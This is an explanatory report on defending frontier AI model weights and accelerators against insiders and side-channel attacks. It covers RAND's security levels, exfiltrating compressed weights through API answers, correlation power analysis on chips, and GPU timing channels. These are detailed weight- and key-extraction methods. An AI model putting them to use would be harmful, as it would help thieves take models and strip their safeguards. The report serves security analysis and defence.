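# Protecting AI model weights and accelerators from side-channel attacks and insiders

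## What is protected, and against whom

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A language model answers a prompt through multiplications and additions that use billions of these numbers. Anyone who has the weights, knows the model's architecture (the fixed plan of the calculation) and can rent suitable computers can run the model. Most frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable models, therefore keep the weights of their best models secret.

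Firewalls, passwords and software updates provide much of the protection for model weights and accelerators, but two kinds of attack bypass them. The first uses side channels, which are unintended physical or timing effects of computation. An accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI models, draws power, heats up and emits electromagnetic radiation as it computes, and an attacker who measures such effects can sometimes infer the data inside. The second involves insiders, people with authorised access to an organisation's systems, premises or information who misuse it or whose access others misuse.

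### Why a copy is enough, and where the copies are

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the large cost of training and pays only to run the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American policy research organisation RAND that later work builds on, gives reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) at the time. The thief also needs the architecture, but RAND expects this to be a small obstacle because the architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights and may be inferable from their structure.

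Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that a developer cannot monitor how a thief uses a stolen model. Developers normally watch for abuse at the API, the interface through which customers' programs send prompts, but a thief runs the model elsewhere, where nobody at the developer sees the requests. Nevo also says a thief can use fine-tuning, a short round of further training, to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, adds that whoever strips the safeguards could also redistribute the unconstrained model at scale.

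A developer cannot revoke stolen weights the way it can change a leaked password. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. How long a stolen copy stays valuable depends on what the thief wants. Nevo granted that a competitor gains less from it as better models appear, but a model that can help someone do serious harm can still do so after its successor is released.

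RAND considered five environments that hold copies of the weights: training, research on the trained model, the developer's own internal use, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines. Copies also exist in places nobody planned for. Training runs leave checkpoints (snapshots of the weights at intermediate stages), operators make backups, and a researcher may copy a model to another server for a week and forget about it.

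While a model runs, the accelerators hold another copy of its weights in memory. A model of a terabyte or more does not fit on one chip, so operators split it across many, which exchange data over fast links throughout the computation. Accelerator memory is not always private. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw in graphics processors disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read another's memory, possibly including weights.

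Encryption at rest protects the weight files in storage, and encryption in transit protects them as they move between machines. Neither protects the weights while the model runs, because a chip can only multiply by a number that it holds in readable form. A server that stores and receives only ciphertext can therefore still have the plain weights in its memory, and if it serves a public API day and night, they are there almost all the time. Encryption in use, better known as confidential computing, is meant to protect data during processing as well, by keeping it encrypted or isolated.

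### Theft, side channels, faults and imitation

Four different things can go under the name of "stealing a model", and the defences against them differ.

Direct theft means copying the weights file. The attacker may break in over the network, steal a drive or find an unmonitored copy. In one of RAND's examples from outside AI, Uber kept backups of user databases in a less secure, non-production environment, where attackers exploited them.

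A side-channel attack leaves the file alone and measures the machine. Nevo's example is RSA, a widely used encryption method in which a computer raises a number to a secret power. The usual shortcut is to go through the secret exponent bit by bit, squaring at every step and adding a multiplication whenever the bit is 1. Squaring and multiplying draw different amounts of electricity, so a recording of the power use shows the sequence of operations, and the sequence spells out the secret. Nevo put the time needed to break the encryption this way at minutes. (Implementers have known of the problem for well over a decade, and the example shows the principle better than the present state of RSA.)

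In a fault attack, the attacker disturbs the hardware so that it computes or stores something wrong, whereas a side-channel attack reads data. Briefly disturbing a chip's clock or supply voltage can make it skip an instruction. If that instruction checks a password, the chip continues as though the check had succeeded. The two categories overlap. In differential fault analysis, an attacker causes errors in an encryption chip and works out the key by comparing faulty results with correct ones, and RAND lists this technique among the side channels.

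Imitating a model requires no access beyond an ordinary customer account. The process, called distillation, involves sending the model many prompts and training a new model on the answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that the copies typically fall well short of the original. A related technique recovers actual parameters from API answers, and researchers have used it to extract one layer of several OpenAI models. Both techniques concern what an API should reveal, and neither is discussed further here.

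### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The RAND study sorts 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to reach the weights or get a step closer to them, into nine categories. Four cover familiar kinds of hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it, for instance through a neglected copy. The fifth covers attacks specific to AI. The sixth includes side channels, wiretaps and ways into networks that have no internet connection. The other three are unauthorised physical access (up to and including military takeover), supply chain attacks, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and placing trained candidates in sensitive jobs. RAND included a vector if it found evidence of successful use in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts confirmed that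 it had been used in cases that remain secret.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and each class includes the capacities of the classes below it. A system at one of the five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, should stop attackers in the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| OC1 / SL1 | Amateurs: many hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
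| OC2 / SL2 | Professional opportunists: individual hackers, and capable groups when the target is a low priority for them |
| OC3 / SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
| OC4 / SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, the top nations being able to run more than 100 a year |
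| OC5 / SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

OC5 means roughly a thousand specialists working for years on a single operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as levels that can "likely" thwart their attackers, but because OC5 attackers are so capable, it says only that SL5 could "plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024, RAND judged that nobody could reach SL5 yet.

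The scheme covers insiders only from SL3 upwards. RAND leaves them out of the threat model at SL2, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Meeting SL2 therefore does not show that a developer is protected against its own staff. RAND put insiders in the same class as criminal syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap. The classes are cumulative, so OC4 and OC5 operations can also use insiders, backed by an intelligence service. Side-channel protection starts at SL4, which calls for protection against the simplest ways of picking up emanations, and SL5 calls for advanced countermeasures.

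The feasibility scores behind these levels are expert judgements. RAND interviewed 32 people (its conclusion says 31): six government specialists in information security, six security experts from industry, fourteen senior staff of frontier AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. The experts estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a single operation of each class was to succeed with each vector. RAND showed them tentative scores, heard their objections, held workshops and chose a rounded score at the centre of their opinions, overruling them only where known cases contradicted them. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors.

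The assumed victim was an average technology company with SL1 defences, plus whatever defence the vector is meant to defeat. An attack counted as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even as one step in a longer attack. The scores therefore indicate an ordinary firm's exposure fairly well, but a hardened developer's much less well. They also directly shaped the security levels, since a defence against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on it. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, and a company that worries only about criminals could reasonably ignore them. The experts disagreed more about the two strongest attacker classes than about the others, and they disagreed particularly about side channels.

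### Terabytes of weights and a key of 32 bytes

The size of model weights is the defender's main natural advantage. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call weights "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* because nobody can memorise terabytes or pass them on in conversation, and moving them out of a building unnoticed is difficult. The key that decrypts the weights lacks this advantage because it is only 32 bytes long under RAND's benchmark of 256-bit encryption at rest, which applies from SL2 upwards.

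The difference in size between the weights and the key matters most when an attacker can extract data only slowly. RAND suggests 400 kilobytes an hour as an example of a limit on what researchers may take out of a protected server. At that rate, extracting a terabyte would take about 285 years, while extracting a key would take a third of a second. Side channels are also usually slow. RAND reports that many therefore consider it infeasible to leak a full set of weights through one, but realistic to leak the key.

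A thief who steals a key, however, still needs the encrypted weights, and that file is as large as the unencrypted one. The key lets the thief read encrypted copies that had seemed harmless, such as a backup with a storage provider, a discarded drive or a recording of network traffic. Some keys and credentials also let a thief pose as someone entitled to the weights when connecting to a server.

The size argument has limits of its own, and Brown and colleagues set out to find them. They imagine an attacker who has already broken into a server and smuggles the weights out by hiding pieces of them in ordinary answers to fake customer accounts. The number of days this takes is

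T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

where M is the size of the model in bits, c the fraction of that size left after compression, E the data sent to each user per day, N the number of accounts the attacker controls, and s the share of the output that can carry hidden data. If the defender has a fixed chance p of noticing on any one day, the attack succeeds with probability (1 − p)^T. Compression therefore pays twice. With p at 1 per cent, a theft that lasts 100 days succeeds about 37 per cent of the time, and one that is sixteen times faster succeeds about 94 per cent of the time.

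A thief can compress a model more than its developers would, because they need it to run fast, whereas the thief can accept a file that is useless until further training repairs it. Brown and colleagues achieved roughly sixteenfold compression. They reduced Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, to 1.15 bits per parameter and retrained it on about 0.01 per cent as much text as its makers had used. It lost 1.6 per cent in accuracy on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test. A model with 7 billion parameters did less well. At 1.52 bits, and with much less retraining, it scored 48.5 on the same test, where guessing yields 25. They also suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model might shrink 160-fold, but they base this on how closely the compressed numbers match the originals and did not test what the restored model can do. Nobody has published such a result for a frontier model. It seems prudent to assume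 that a thief could compress the weights at least tenfold, the margin RAND had already recommended in 2024. A tenfold reduction would cut the 285 years above only to about 28.

Brown and colleagues exclude one attacker from the start, the insider on the premises who can plug in a drive. A terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the size of the weights offers very little protection against this insider unless the building and the machines prevent the copying.

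### Know-how that fits in a head

Weights are also easier to protect because hardly anyone needs to read them. Researchers and customers need a model's answers, which a developer can provide through an interface that returns nothing else. Engineers, however, must know a model's architecture to improve it. RAND gave this as one reason for concentrating on weights, since many more people must know the architecture and any of them could leave with it memorized. Accelerator designs are hard to protect for the same reason. The complete layout may be a large file, but the specification is a smaller document, and the people who wrote it remember its important ideas.

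Two years later, RAND published *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which covers the techniques and design know-how that make models better. These insights are spread over source code, documents, messages, experiments and people, and a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough to reveal one. The report lists 44 attack vectors, again in nine categories, and defines five insight security levels against the same five classes of attacker.

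The central remedy that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means limiting where a complete insight exists and how many people know it. The first two levels mostly extend ordinary company practice, and controls on insiders begin at the third, as they do for weights. The fourth and fifth are much more burdensome, requiring isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Research depends on people talking to each other, so a developer that applied these rules to all of its know-how would lose much of its productivity. The paper leaves each organisation to decide which insights justify that loss.

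## Reading weights from power use and electromagnetic signals

The electricity a chip uses varies with the data it processes, and restricting who may read a file does not prevent this. Researchers have used this variation since the 1990s to extract encryption keys from smart cards and other small devices. More recently, they have used the same methods to recover neural network weights from microcontrollers (the small processors in appliances and sensors), graphics chips made for robots and cameras and, in a very limited way, a desktop graphics card. Frontier models run on much larger machines, and it is not obvious how much of this work applies to them.

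### Why a chip leaks

A chip holds numbers in binary, with a high voltage for 1 and a low voltage for 0. The transistors that switch these voltages use little current while a value stays the same. When a value changes, charge flows onto or off a wire, and the chip draws a short pulse of current. The number of pulses at any moment depends on the numbers the chip is processing. Changing currents also create electromagnetic fields, so a receiver near the chip can pick up much the same information without a connection to the power supply.

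Only a small part of the signal is useful to an attacker. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, write the total power as

P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise

where P_data depends on the numbers, P_op depends on the type of operation, P_const stays the same and P_noise is random. The attacker wants the part of P_data that comes from one calculation with one secret weight. Whatever else switches at the same moment gets in the way.

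Attackers predict that part with one of two simple models. In the first, the signal rises with the Hamming weight (HW) of the value in use, which is the number of 1s in its binary form. Six is 110 in binary, so HW(6) = 2. In the second, the signal rises with the Hamming distance (HD) between a value and the one that replaces it, which is the number of bits that flip. Six (0110) and nine (1001) both have a Hamming weight of 2, but the Hamming distance between them is 4. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) associates Hamming-weight leakage with values that travel over a shared connection inside the chip, and Hamming-distance leakage with registers, the small stores beside the arithmetic units, when a new value overwrites an old one.

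### Correlation power analysis

Neural networks spend most of their time on weighted sums. The hardware multiplies each input by a weight and adds the products, and it has to do this in steps because no single instruction can take an arbitrarily long list of numbers. The running total after each step is called a partial sum:

z(i+1) = w(i)x(i) + z(i), with z(0) = 0

Here x(i) is an input and w(i) is its weight. An attacker who knows the inputs and the total so far has only one unknown to find at each step. Two 16-bit weights have more than four billion possible combinations, but an attacker who finds them one at a time needs to test only about 131,000 values.

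In correlation power analysis, the standard method for this, the attacker records the power or electromagnetic signal while the model runs on many different known inputs. The recording of each run is called a trace. For each value the first weight could have, the attacker calculates the partial sum it would produce with every input, and uses one of the two Hamming models to predict the resulting signals. They then compare these predictions with the signals measured when the chip computed that sum, using Pearson's correlation coefficient. The coefficient is 1 if predictions and measurements rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The attacker keeps the best candidate and uses it to calculate the partial sums for the next weight. Once they have all the weights of a layer, they can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs of the following layer.

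Correlation is unaffected by the signal's scale or any constant offset, so the attacker does not need to know how much current one bit draws. The attack still requires knowledge of the model's architecture and inputs that vary.

An example shows how the method works and where it fails. Suppose the secret weight is 3, the measurements contain no noise, and the attacker supplies the inputs 1 to 5. The products are 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, with Hamming weights of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 4.

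| Candidate weight | Predicted products | Their Hamming weights | Correlation with the measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 1, 2, 1, 2 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 | 2, 2, 4, 2, 3 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 6, 12, 18, 24, 30 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 4 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | undefined |

The attacker can reject candidates 1 and 5. The predicted signal for candidate 7 is constant for these inputs, so it has no correlation with the measurements. Candidates 3 and 6 tie, and more inputs would not separate them. Doubling a binary number only adds a 0 at the end, so 3x and 6x always have the same number of 1s. A known total from earlier steps would break the tie. If the total was 1, the sums would be 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 for candidate 3 and 7, 13, 19, 25 and 31 for candidate 6, and their Hamming weights are quite different.

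AES, the most widely used encryption standard, combines each byte of data with a byte of the key and passes the result through a fixed table that scrambles it. If a guess at the key byte is wrong by a single bit, the table gives an apparently unrelated result, so nearly right guesses don't help the attacker, but the right one stands out clearly. Multiplying by a weight involves no such scrambling. With the floating-point numbers that most models use, a candidate close to the true weight gives almost the right results, so the attacker can find an approximate value with a coarse search and then refine it. However, the exact weight is harder to pick out than a key byte, because neighbouring candidates lead to nearly or completely identical predicted measurements.

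### What researchers have recovered

CSI NN (2019), by Lejla Batina and three colleagues, applied correlation analysis to the weights of neural networks. The team measured electromagnetic emissions from microcontrollers, which carry out multiplications one after another. According to Brosch and colleagues, the attack could fully reverse-engineer an unknown network, including its architecture. However, the networks were small, and the attack recovered floating-point weights with only limited precision.

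In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered every bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight, again on a microcontroller. To supplement the Hamming model, they first loaded the board with known random weights, recorded 50,000 traces and worked out the typical signal for each Hamming weight. Then they attacked a fixed network on the same board. A 32-bit number has about four billion possible values, so they searched in stages. They tested 40,001 candidates between −2 and 2 using only the upper bits of the product, refined the six best, and finally compared individual neighbouring numbers using all 32 bits.

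This gave the exact weight in 99 of 100 repetitions with 171 traces, and in all of them with 263 or more. The strongest wrong candidates were a half, a quarter and other power-of-two fractions of the true value, which is the floating-point version of the tie between 3 and 6. The result covers only one of the network's 67 weights, and the researchers chose the easiest one, the first weight of the first layer, which the chip multiplies directly by a number the attacker supplies. They also did not test whether what they learned from one board would work on another.

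A graphics processor, or GPU, is much harder to read than a microcontroller because it carries out many calculations at once, in an order that varies from run to run. Earlier attacks on GPUs had recovered architectures but no weights. In BarraCUDA, Horvath and colleagues recovered weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson modules, which manufacturers build into products such as cameras and drones. They attacked EfficientNet, an image-recognition network of realistic design, but filled it with random weights instead of trained ones and targeted only its first two layers. Each 16-bit weight they tried took up to 20 million traces to recover. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, puts the effort at about 15 million traces over ten days. For 8-bit weights on the newer module, one day of recording and another of processing were enough. In both cases, the analysis then took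 five or six minutes of computing per weight. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines on preventing physical access.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extended the attack to Tensor Cores, the units in Nvidia chips that multiply whole blocks of numbers and do most of the computation for language models. A GPU runs calculations in groups of 32, and within a group the same weight is often multiplied by many different inputs at once. BarraCUDA predicted the signal from one of these calculations and treated the others as noise. Kraken predicts the summed signal from all calculations that share the weight, so it can use part of what BarraCUDA treated as noise. It can also combine signals from several moments when the chip reuses the same weight.

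With this approach, the researchers recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network on the newer Jetson module. They give both 100,000 and 300,000 as the average number of traces per weight, compared with millions in BarraCUDA. In one example that combined three moments, about 10,000 traces were enough. The attacker must control the inputs, because each result in this network mixes four weights. Setting three of the four inputs to zero makes the result depend on only one weight.

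Kraken also includes the only one of these experiments that used a language model. The researchers ran Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a desktop graphics card and measured its emissions from up to a metre away, in some cases through a pane of glass. They could see how many tokens the model generated and found statistical evidence that the signal depends on the weights, which means that information about weights can leak without anyone touching the GPU. They then tried to identify single weights from 2 million traces, assuming they already knew the other seven weights in the same calculation. The true weight ranked first among 5,106 candidates in one of three examples, while 4 and 11 wrong candidates scored higher in the other two. Horvath and colleagues describe this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical to exploit, and they expect that metal shielding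 would stop it.

### What a perfect measurement would yield

BarraCUDA concluded that well-resourced attackers could extract moderate-size models. Three of its five authors later worked on a study that casts doubt on this. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied attempts to recover a whole trained network instead of a few weights near its beginning. They simulated an attacker with perfect measurements to separate the basic difficulty of the attack from measurement problems. Each simulated trace contains the exact Hamming weight or distance for every weight's partial sum, without noise, and the attacker knows which value belongs to which weight. The attack goes through the network in order and relies on its own earlier guesses, so mistakes can carry over, a problem that earlier studies had mostly ignored.

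The main target was a classifier that sorts small pictures into ten categories. The researchers also attacked two better-known image networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-18, and the AES cipher for comparison.

| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES | – | 16 key bytes | fewer than 10 |
| Small classifier | 8 | about 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | about 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
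| ResNet-18 | 21 | about 11 million weights | more than 200,000 |

The figure for AES refers to recovering the exact key, while those for the networks refer to making a copy that classifies pictures about as accurately as the original. Exact copies are much harder to obtain, and even 150,000 perfect traces left errors in the copy of the small classifier. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have almost the same number of weights but very different depths, which suggests that depth matters more than size. Within VGG-11, the number of traces needed roughly doubled with each layer, from 500 for the second to 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The attack on ResNet-18 failed in the second-to-last layer, after about 2,400 hours of GPU time that would have cost more than $5,000 to rent.

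Qaiss and colleagues identify two causes. One is that the data become less varied as they pass through the network. A classifier reduces thousands of pixel values to a single label, and in its deeper layers different pictures produce increasingly similar numbers. If one of a layer's inputs is zero for nearly every picture, the traces contain almost no evidence about the weight it is multiplied by. The random inputs used in earlier attacks make this worse, and real photographs work considerably better.

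Random weights were a poor substitute for trained ones. With BarraCUDA's method of choosing them, the numbers in the simulated classifier grew too large for the 16-bit format. With another common method, they shrank towards zero. In both cases every guess was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards, whereas the attack got much further into the trained network. The researchers also found a partial remedy for low variety. Image networks apply the same weight at many positions in an image, so the attacker can pick the position where that weight is applied to the most varied inputs. Without this step, the attack on VGG-11 failed even with 40,000 traces.

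The other cause is rounding. A 16-bit floating-point number keeps only ten binary digits after the first, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers widen as the numbers grow. The gap is about 0.001 just above 1 and about 0.008 just above 8. If the running total is 8, adding 0.001 or 0.003 leaves it at 8, so two neighbouring candidates for a weight can produce exactly the same partial sum. On average, neighbouring candidates gave the same result for about a quarter of the inputs through the multiplication alone, for about half once the second weight of a sum was added, and for nearly all towards the end of long sums. If two candidates agree on every input, more traces can't separate them, as with 3 and 6 in the example above. These collisions affect the Hamming distance less than the Hamming weight. To make a working copy of the small classifier, an attacker needed 5,000 traces with the Hamming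 distance and 20,000 with the Hamming weight.

Rounding also explains why approximate copies are much easier to obtain. When Qaiss and colleagues changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, the partial sums usually returned to their original values within a few steps. Many networks also replace negative results with zero, which removes further errors. The differences the attacker cannot see are often too small to affect the network's answers.

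An attacker doesn't need the exact weights to get a working model or to prepare inputs that fool the original. The copies made with 5,000 traces were as useful for preparing such inputs as the original model. An attacker who recovers only the early layers can keep them and train the rest, which takes less training data than starting from scratch.

All these results assume noise-free measurements, and even a little noise greatly increases the number of traces needed. For the small classifier, a low level of noise raised that number to about 200,000. Doubling the noise raised it to 400,000, and at four times the original level 800,000 traces were not enough. To find a realistic level, the researchers simulated BarraCUDA's experiment and increased the noise until their success rate was similar to BarraCUDA's. The resulting noise had a standard deviation of 850, in units in which the Hamming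 weight of a 16-bit number ranges from 0 to 16. They then attacked a trained EfficientNet at this level, without the help of known earlier weights. With 12.24 million traces, they recovered exactly 33.9 per cent of the first layer's weights and less than 2 per cent of the second layer's.

The figure of more than ten million traces for one layer therefore describes BarraCUDA's method well but is not a physical limit. The noise estimate is indirect and comes from a single experiment. Kraken has since reduced the number of traces by combining many uses of each weight, whereas the simulation used only one per trace. The failure on ResNet-18 is stronger evidence because it occurred without any noise, so better instruments alone would not help. But it still concerns only one family of attacks on image classifiers. Qaiss and colleagues tested no language model, and they think models with integer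 weights might be easier to attack because integers avoid the rounding of floating-point sums.

### From edge devices to data centres

None of these experiments recovered a weight from a data-centre accelerator. As far as Qaiss and colleagues know, nobody had previously extracted all the layers of a realistic trained model even from an edge device, which an attacker can take home and open. Any claim about frontier models is therefore an extrapolation, and its reliability depends on several differences between these experiments and a data centre.

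The first difference that comes to mind is parallelism. Brosch and colleagues studied units that multiply the same input by different weights at the same time, a common arrangement in AI chips, with an attacker who sees only the power use of the whole chip. In their simulation, the right weight stopped scoring highest once about 15 units worked in parallel. On a real programmable chip, eight were enough to defeat the attack, even with 100,000 traces. For an attack on the eighth step of a sum, the correlation of the right weight with n parallel units is approximately

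ρ(n) = 0.48 × e^(−0.51n) + 0.39

It falls quickly and then stays near 0.39. Wrong candidates reach the same level, so this value does not identify the correct one. Because all the units share an input, their power use rises and falls together, and recording more traces does not average out the other units' power use. Extra traces do help when the units process independent inputs.

A data-centre accelerator carries out many thousands of multiplications at once, so recovering its weights from the power use of a whole chip or server looks hopeless by this method. This limit does not apply to measurements taken close to one part of the chip, as in BarraCUDA and Kraken. Different weights multiplied by the same input at the same time obscure each other's signals, but Kraken shows that parallelism can even help an attacker, because multiplying one weight by many known inputs at once strengthens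 its signal.

Batching, or processing several requests together, could help or hinder an attacker. In BarraCUDA, batches of 16 inputs increased recording and processing time on the newer module from about two days to five but did not prevent the attack. In the far-field experiments, the researchers filled each batch of 32 or 128 with copies of one known input. On a public service, most inputs in a batch would come from other customers. The attacker would not know these inputs, and they would probably act as noise. Someone who controlled the whole batch, such as an employee with access to a test system, would not have this problem.

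Language models also give the attacker less control over the numbers that enter the calculation. A user chooses words or parts of words, which the model converts into fixed lists of numbers called embeddings before the first multiplication. Kraken says that attacks with chosen inputs will not work on language models because the attacker cannot set individual numbers to zero. It proposes ways around this, including an attack on the individual multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, but does not demonstrate any of them. Its experiment used Llama, an open model whose embeddings are public. In a secret model, the embedding table is part of the secret weights, so an attacker would have to obtain or infer it before starting correlation analysis.

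Low-precision weights are easier to guess because they have fewer possible values. A 16-bit weight between −5 and 5 has about 35,000 possible values, whereas an 8-bit weight has 256, and according to Horvath and colleagues models typically run at between 4 and 16 bits. Developers can also shorten weights by scaling each block so that its largest weight takes the highest available value, in which case an attacker who knows the block size knows that this value occurs in every block. But hardware tends to combine several short weights in one operation, which makes guessing harder. Four 8-bit weights that enter a sum together have about four billion combinations, and the attacker can avoid testing them all only by controlling the inputs or finding a finer source of leakage.

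The size of frontier models is a more certain obstacle. At BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight, reading the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, a model from 2020, would take one computer about two million years. A million computers working in parallel would need about two years. Depth could be an even bigger obstacle. If the number of traces doubled with each of GPT-3's 96 layers, as it roughly did in VGG-11, the last layer would need about 10^31 traces. Three image networks are a weak basis for this estimate, but Qaiss and colleagues also think their techniques are unlikely to scale to large language models.

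However, an attacker does not always need to steal every weight. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small set of additional weights, and Kraken points out that a thief would need to steal only those. This matters for products built on open models, but much less for frontier developers who train their own.

All the stronger results still require physical access. BarraCUDA assumes an attacker who owns the device, can open it and can run it for days, which is realistic for a camera or a drone. In a data centre, the same attacker would have to be an employee, a hosting company or someone who had tampered with the equipment before delivery. Operators split a large model across many accelerators, so a sensor beside one chip could at best reveal a fraction of the weights. People with that much access can often copy the weights in a simpler way. Side channels become more attractive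 to them if simpler methods are blocked, for instance by encrypting the weights everywhere except inside the chip.

Even then, an attacker who could spend a week beside a running server would probably do better to look for the AES key and steal the encrypted weights file separately. Under the same ideal conditions in which 200,000 traces were not enough to recover all of ResNet-18, fewer than ten traces recovered an AES key. That version of AES had no countermeasures, and both attacks would need many more traces on real hardware. But the key is an easier target because it is small, right and wrong guesses are easy to tell apart, and an error in one key byte does not build up over dozens of layers, as an error in a weight can.

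## Leaks through shared processors, memory and network traffic

Some attacks need only software running on the same machine as the victim's, an ordinary customer account, or a view of the network traffic. Reading a chip's power use or radiation, by contrast, requires a sensor close to it. Cloud companies rent parts of one server to different customers, and a public API serves many people from the same accelerators, so an attacker can share hardware with a victim without entering the building. Timing mostly reveals information about a model's users or its general design, but reading leftover data or flipping bits in memory can expose the weights themselves.

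### How one program slows another

Two programs that need the same piece of hardware at the same time have to take turns. Neither can read the other's data, but each can time its own work to detect when the other is using the hardware. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) demonstrates this with two Nvidia V100 GPUs joined by NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators. One program timed an operation that took 28,356 clock cycles when the other program was not using the link and 68,368 when it was. By switching between using the link and leaving it idle, the other program sent a short text message, one bit at a time.

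That is a covert channel, in which the sender cooperates. A side-channel attacker has no such help and must interpret the delays that the victim's normal work causes. The speed of a covert channel therefore does not reliably indicate how much an attacker could learn from a victim on the same hardware.

### Recognising a model from its delays

A GPU can serve two programs by switching rapidly between them or by running both at once. Either way, the programs may share caches, the small, fast memories that hold recently used data. An attacker can fill part of a cache with data, wait, and read the same data again. If a read now takes longer, the other program has pushed that data out, and the pattern of slow reads shows which parts of the cache it used. Attackers have also used performance counters, the running totals of a chip's activity that help programmers tune their code. In February 2019,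 Nvidia released a driver update that lets administrators restrict access to these counters.

These measurements reveal much more about a model's architecture than about its weights. Large layers keep the hardware busy for longer than small ones, and different types of layer move data in different patterns. But a GPU normally takes the same time to multiply by 3 as by 6, so the value of a weight barely affects the timing. Summaries of this research can obscure the difference. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2023 attack called Spy in the GPU-Box among those that leaked "model parameters". *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025), which has four authors who also worked on the 2023 attack, describes it as an attempt to extract a model's structure.

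NVBleed describes an attack from a different GPU that shares an NVLink connection with the victim's. The attacker repeatedly copies 256 bytes across the link and times each copy. Even a competing transfer of 4 bytes added more than 10 per cent to the time. The researchers recorded ten neural networks in training and eight molecular simulations, and trained classifiers to tell the 18 programs apart. With two V100 GPUs in Google's cloud, timing alone gave an F1 score of 96.8 per cent. (The F1 score combines the share of identifications that are right with the share of cases found, and guessing among 18 programs would give about 6 per cent.) When the victim used eight GPUs, the score fell to 73.4 per cent. Adding performance counters raised it to 85.4 per cent.

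This attack recognises programs that the attacker has recorded beforehand. A spy could use it to learn that a neighbour is training ResNet-50, a well-known image network, but not to learn the design of a secret network, because Zhang and colleagues left the details of individual layers to future work. They also report a leak between virtual machines, the software-defined computers that cloud companies rent out. A spy in one virtual machine identified which of 50 cartoon characters a victim in another was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.6 per cent. However, the spy relied on performance counters, and the researchers had set up both virtual machines themselves inside one rented four-GPU computer, so the experiment does not show that Google places two customers in this position. All the experiments used GPUs from 2016 and 2017, and the team did not test NVSwitch, which connects GPUs in later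 servers.

GPUs without a direct link still share the server's main memory. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker without special privileges can exploit this by timing reads of its own data in that memory. The reads slow down when another GPU writes to many different places there. Language models that are too large for their GPU make such writes constantly, because part of the model stays in main memory. The length of each slow period reveals the length of the answer. On models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the attacker's estimates ranked answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of about 0.99. For one small model whose refusals were much shorter than its answers, the attacker could also detect refusals with a balanced accuracy of 95.5 per cent.

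Even under favourable conditions, the attack worked from start to finish on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs, and requests had to be at least a couple of seconds apart. Against vLLM with LMCache, widely used software for serving models, it did no better than chance in four configurations. That software writes to main memory in short bursts, and the leak seems to need sustained traffic above about 2 gigabytes a second.

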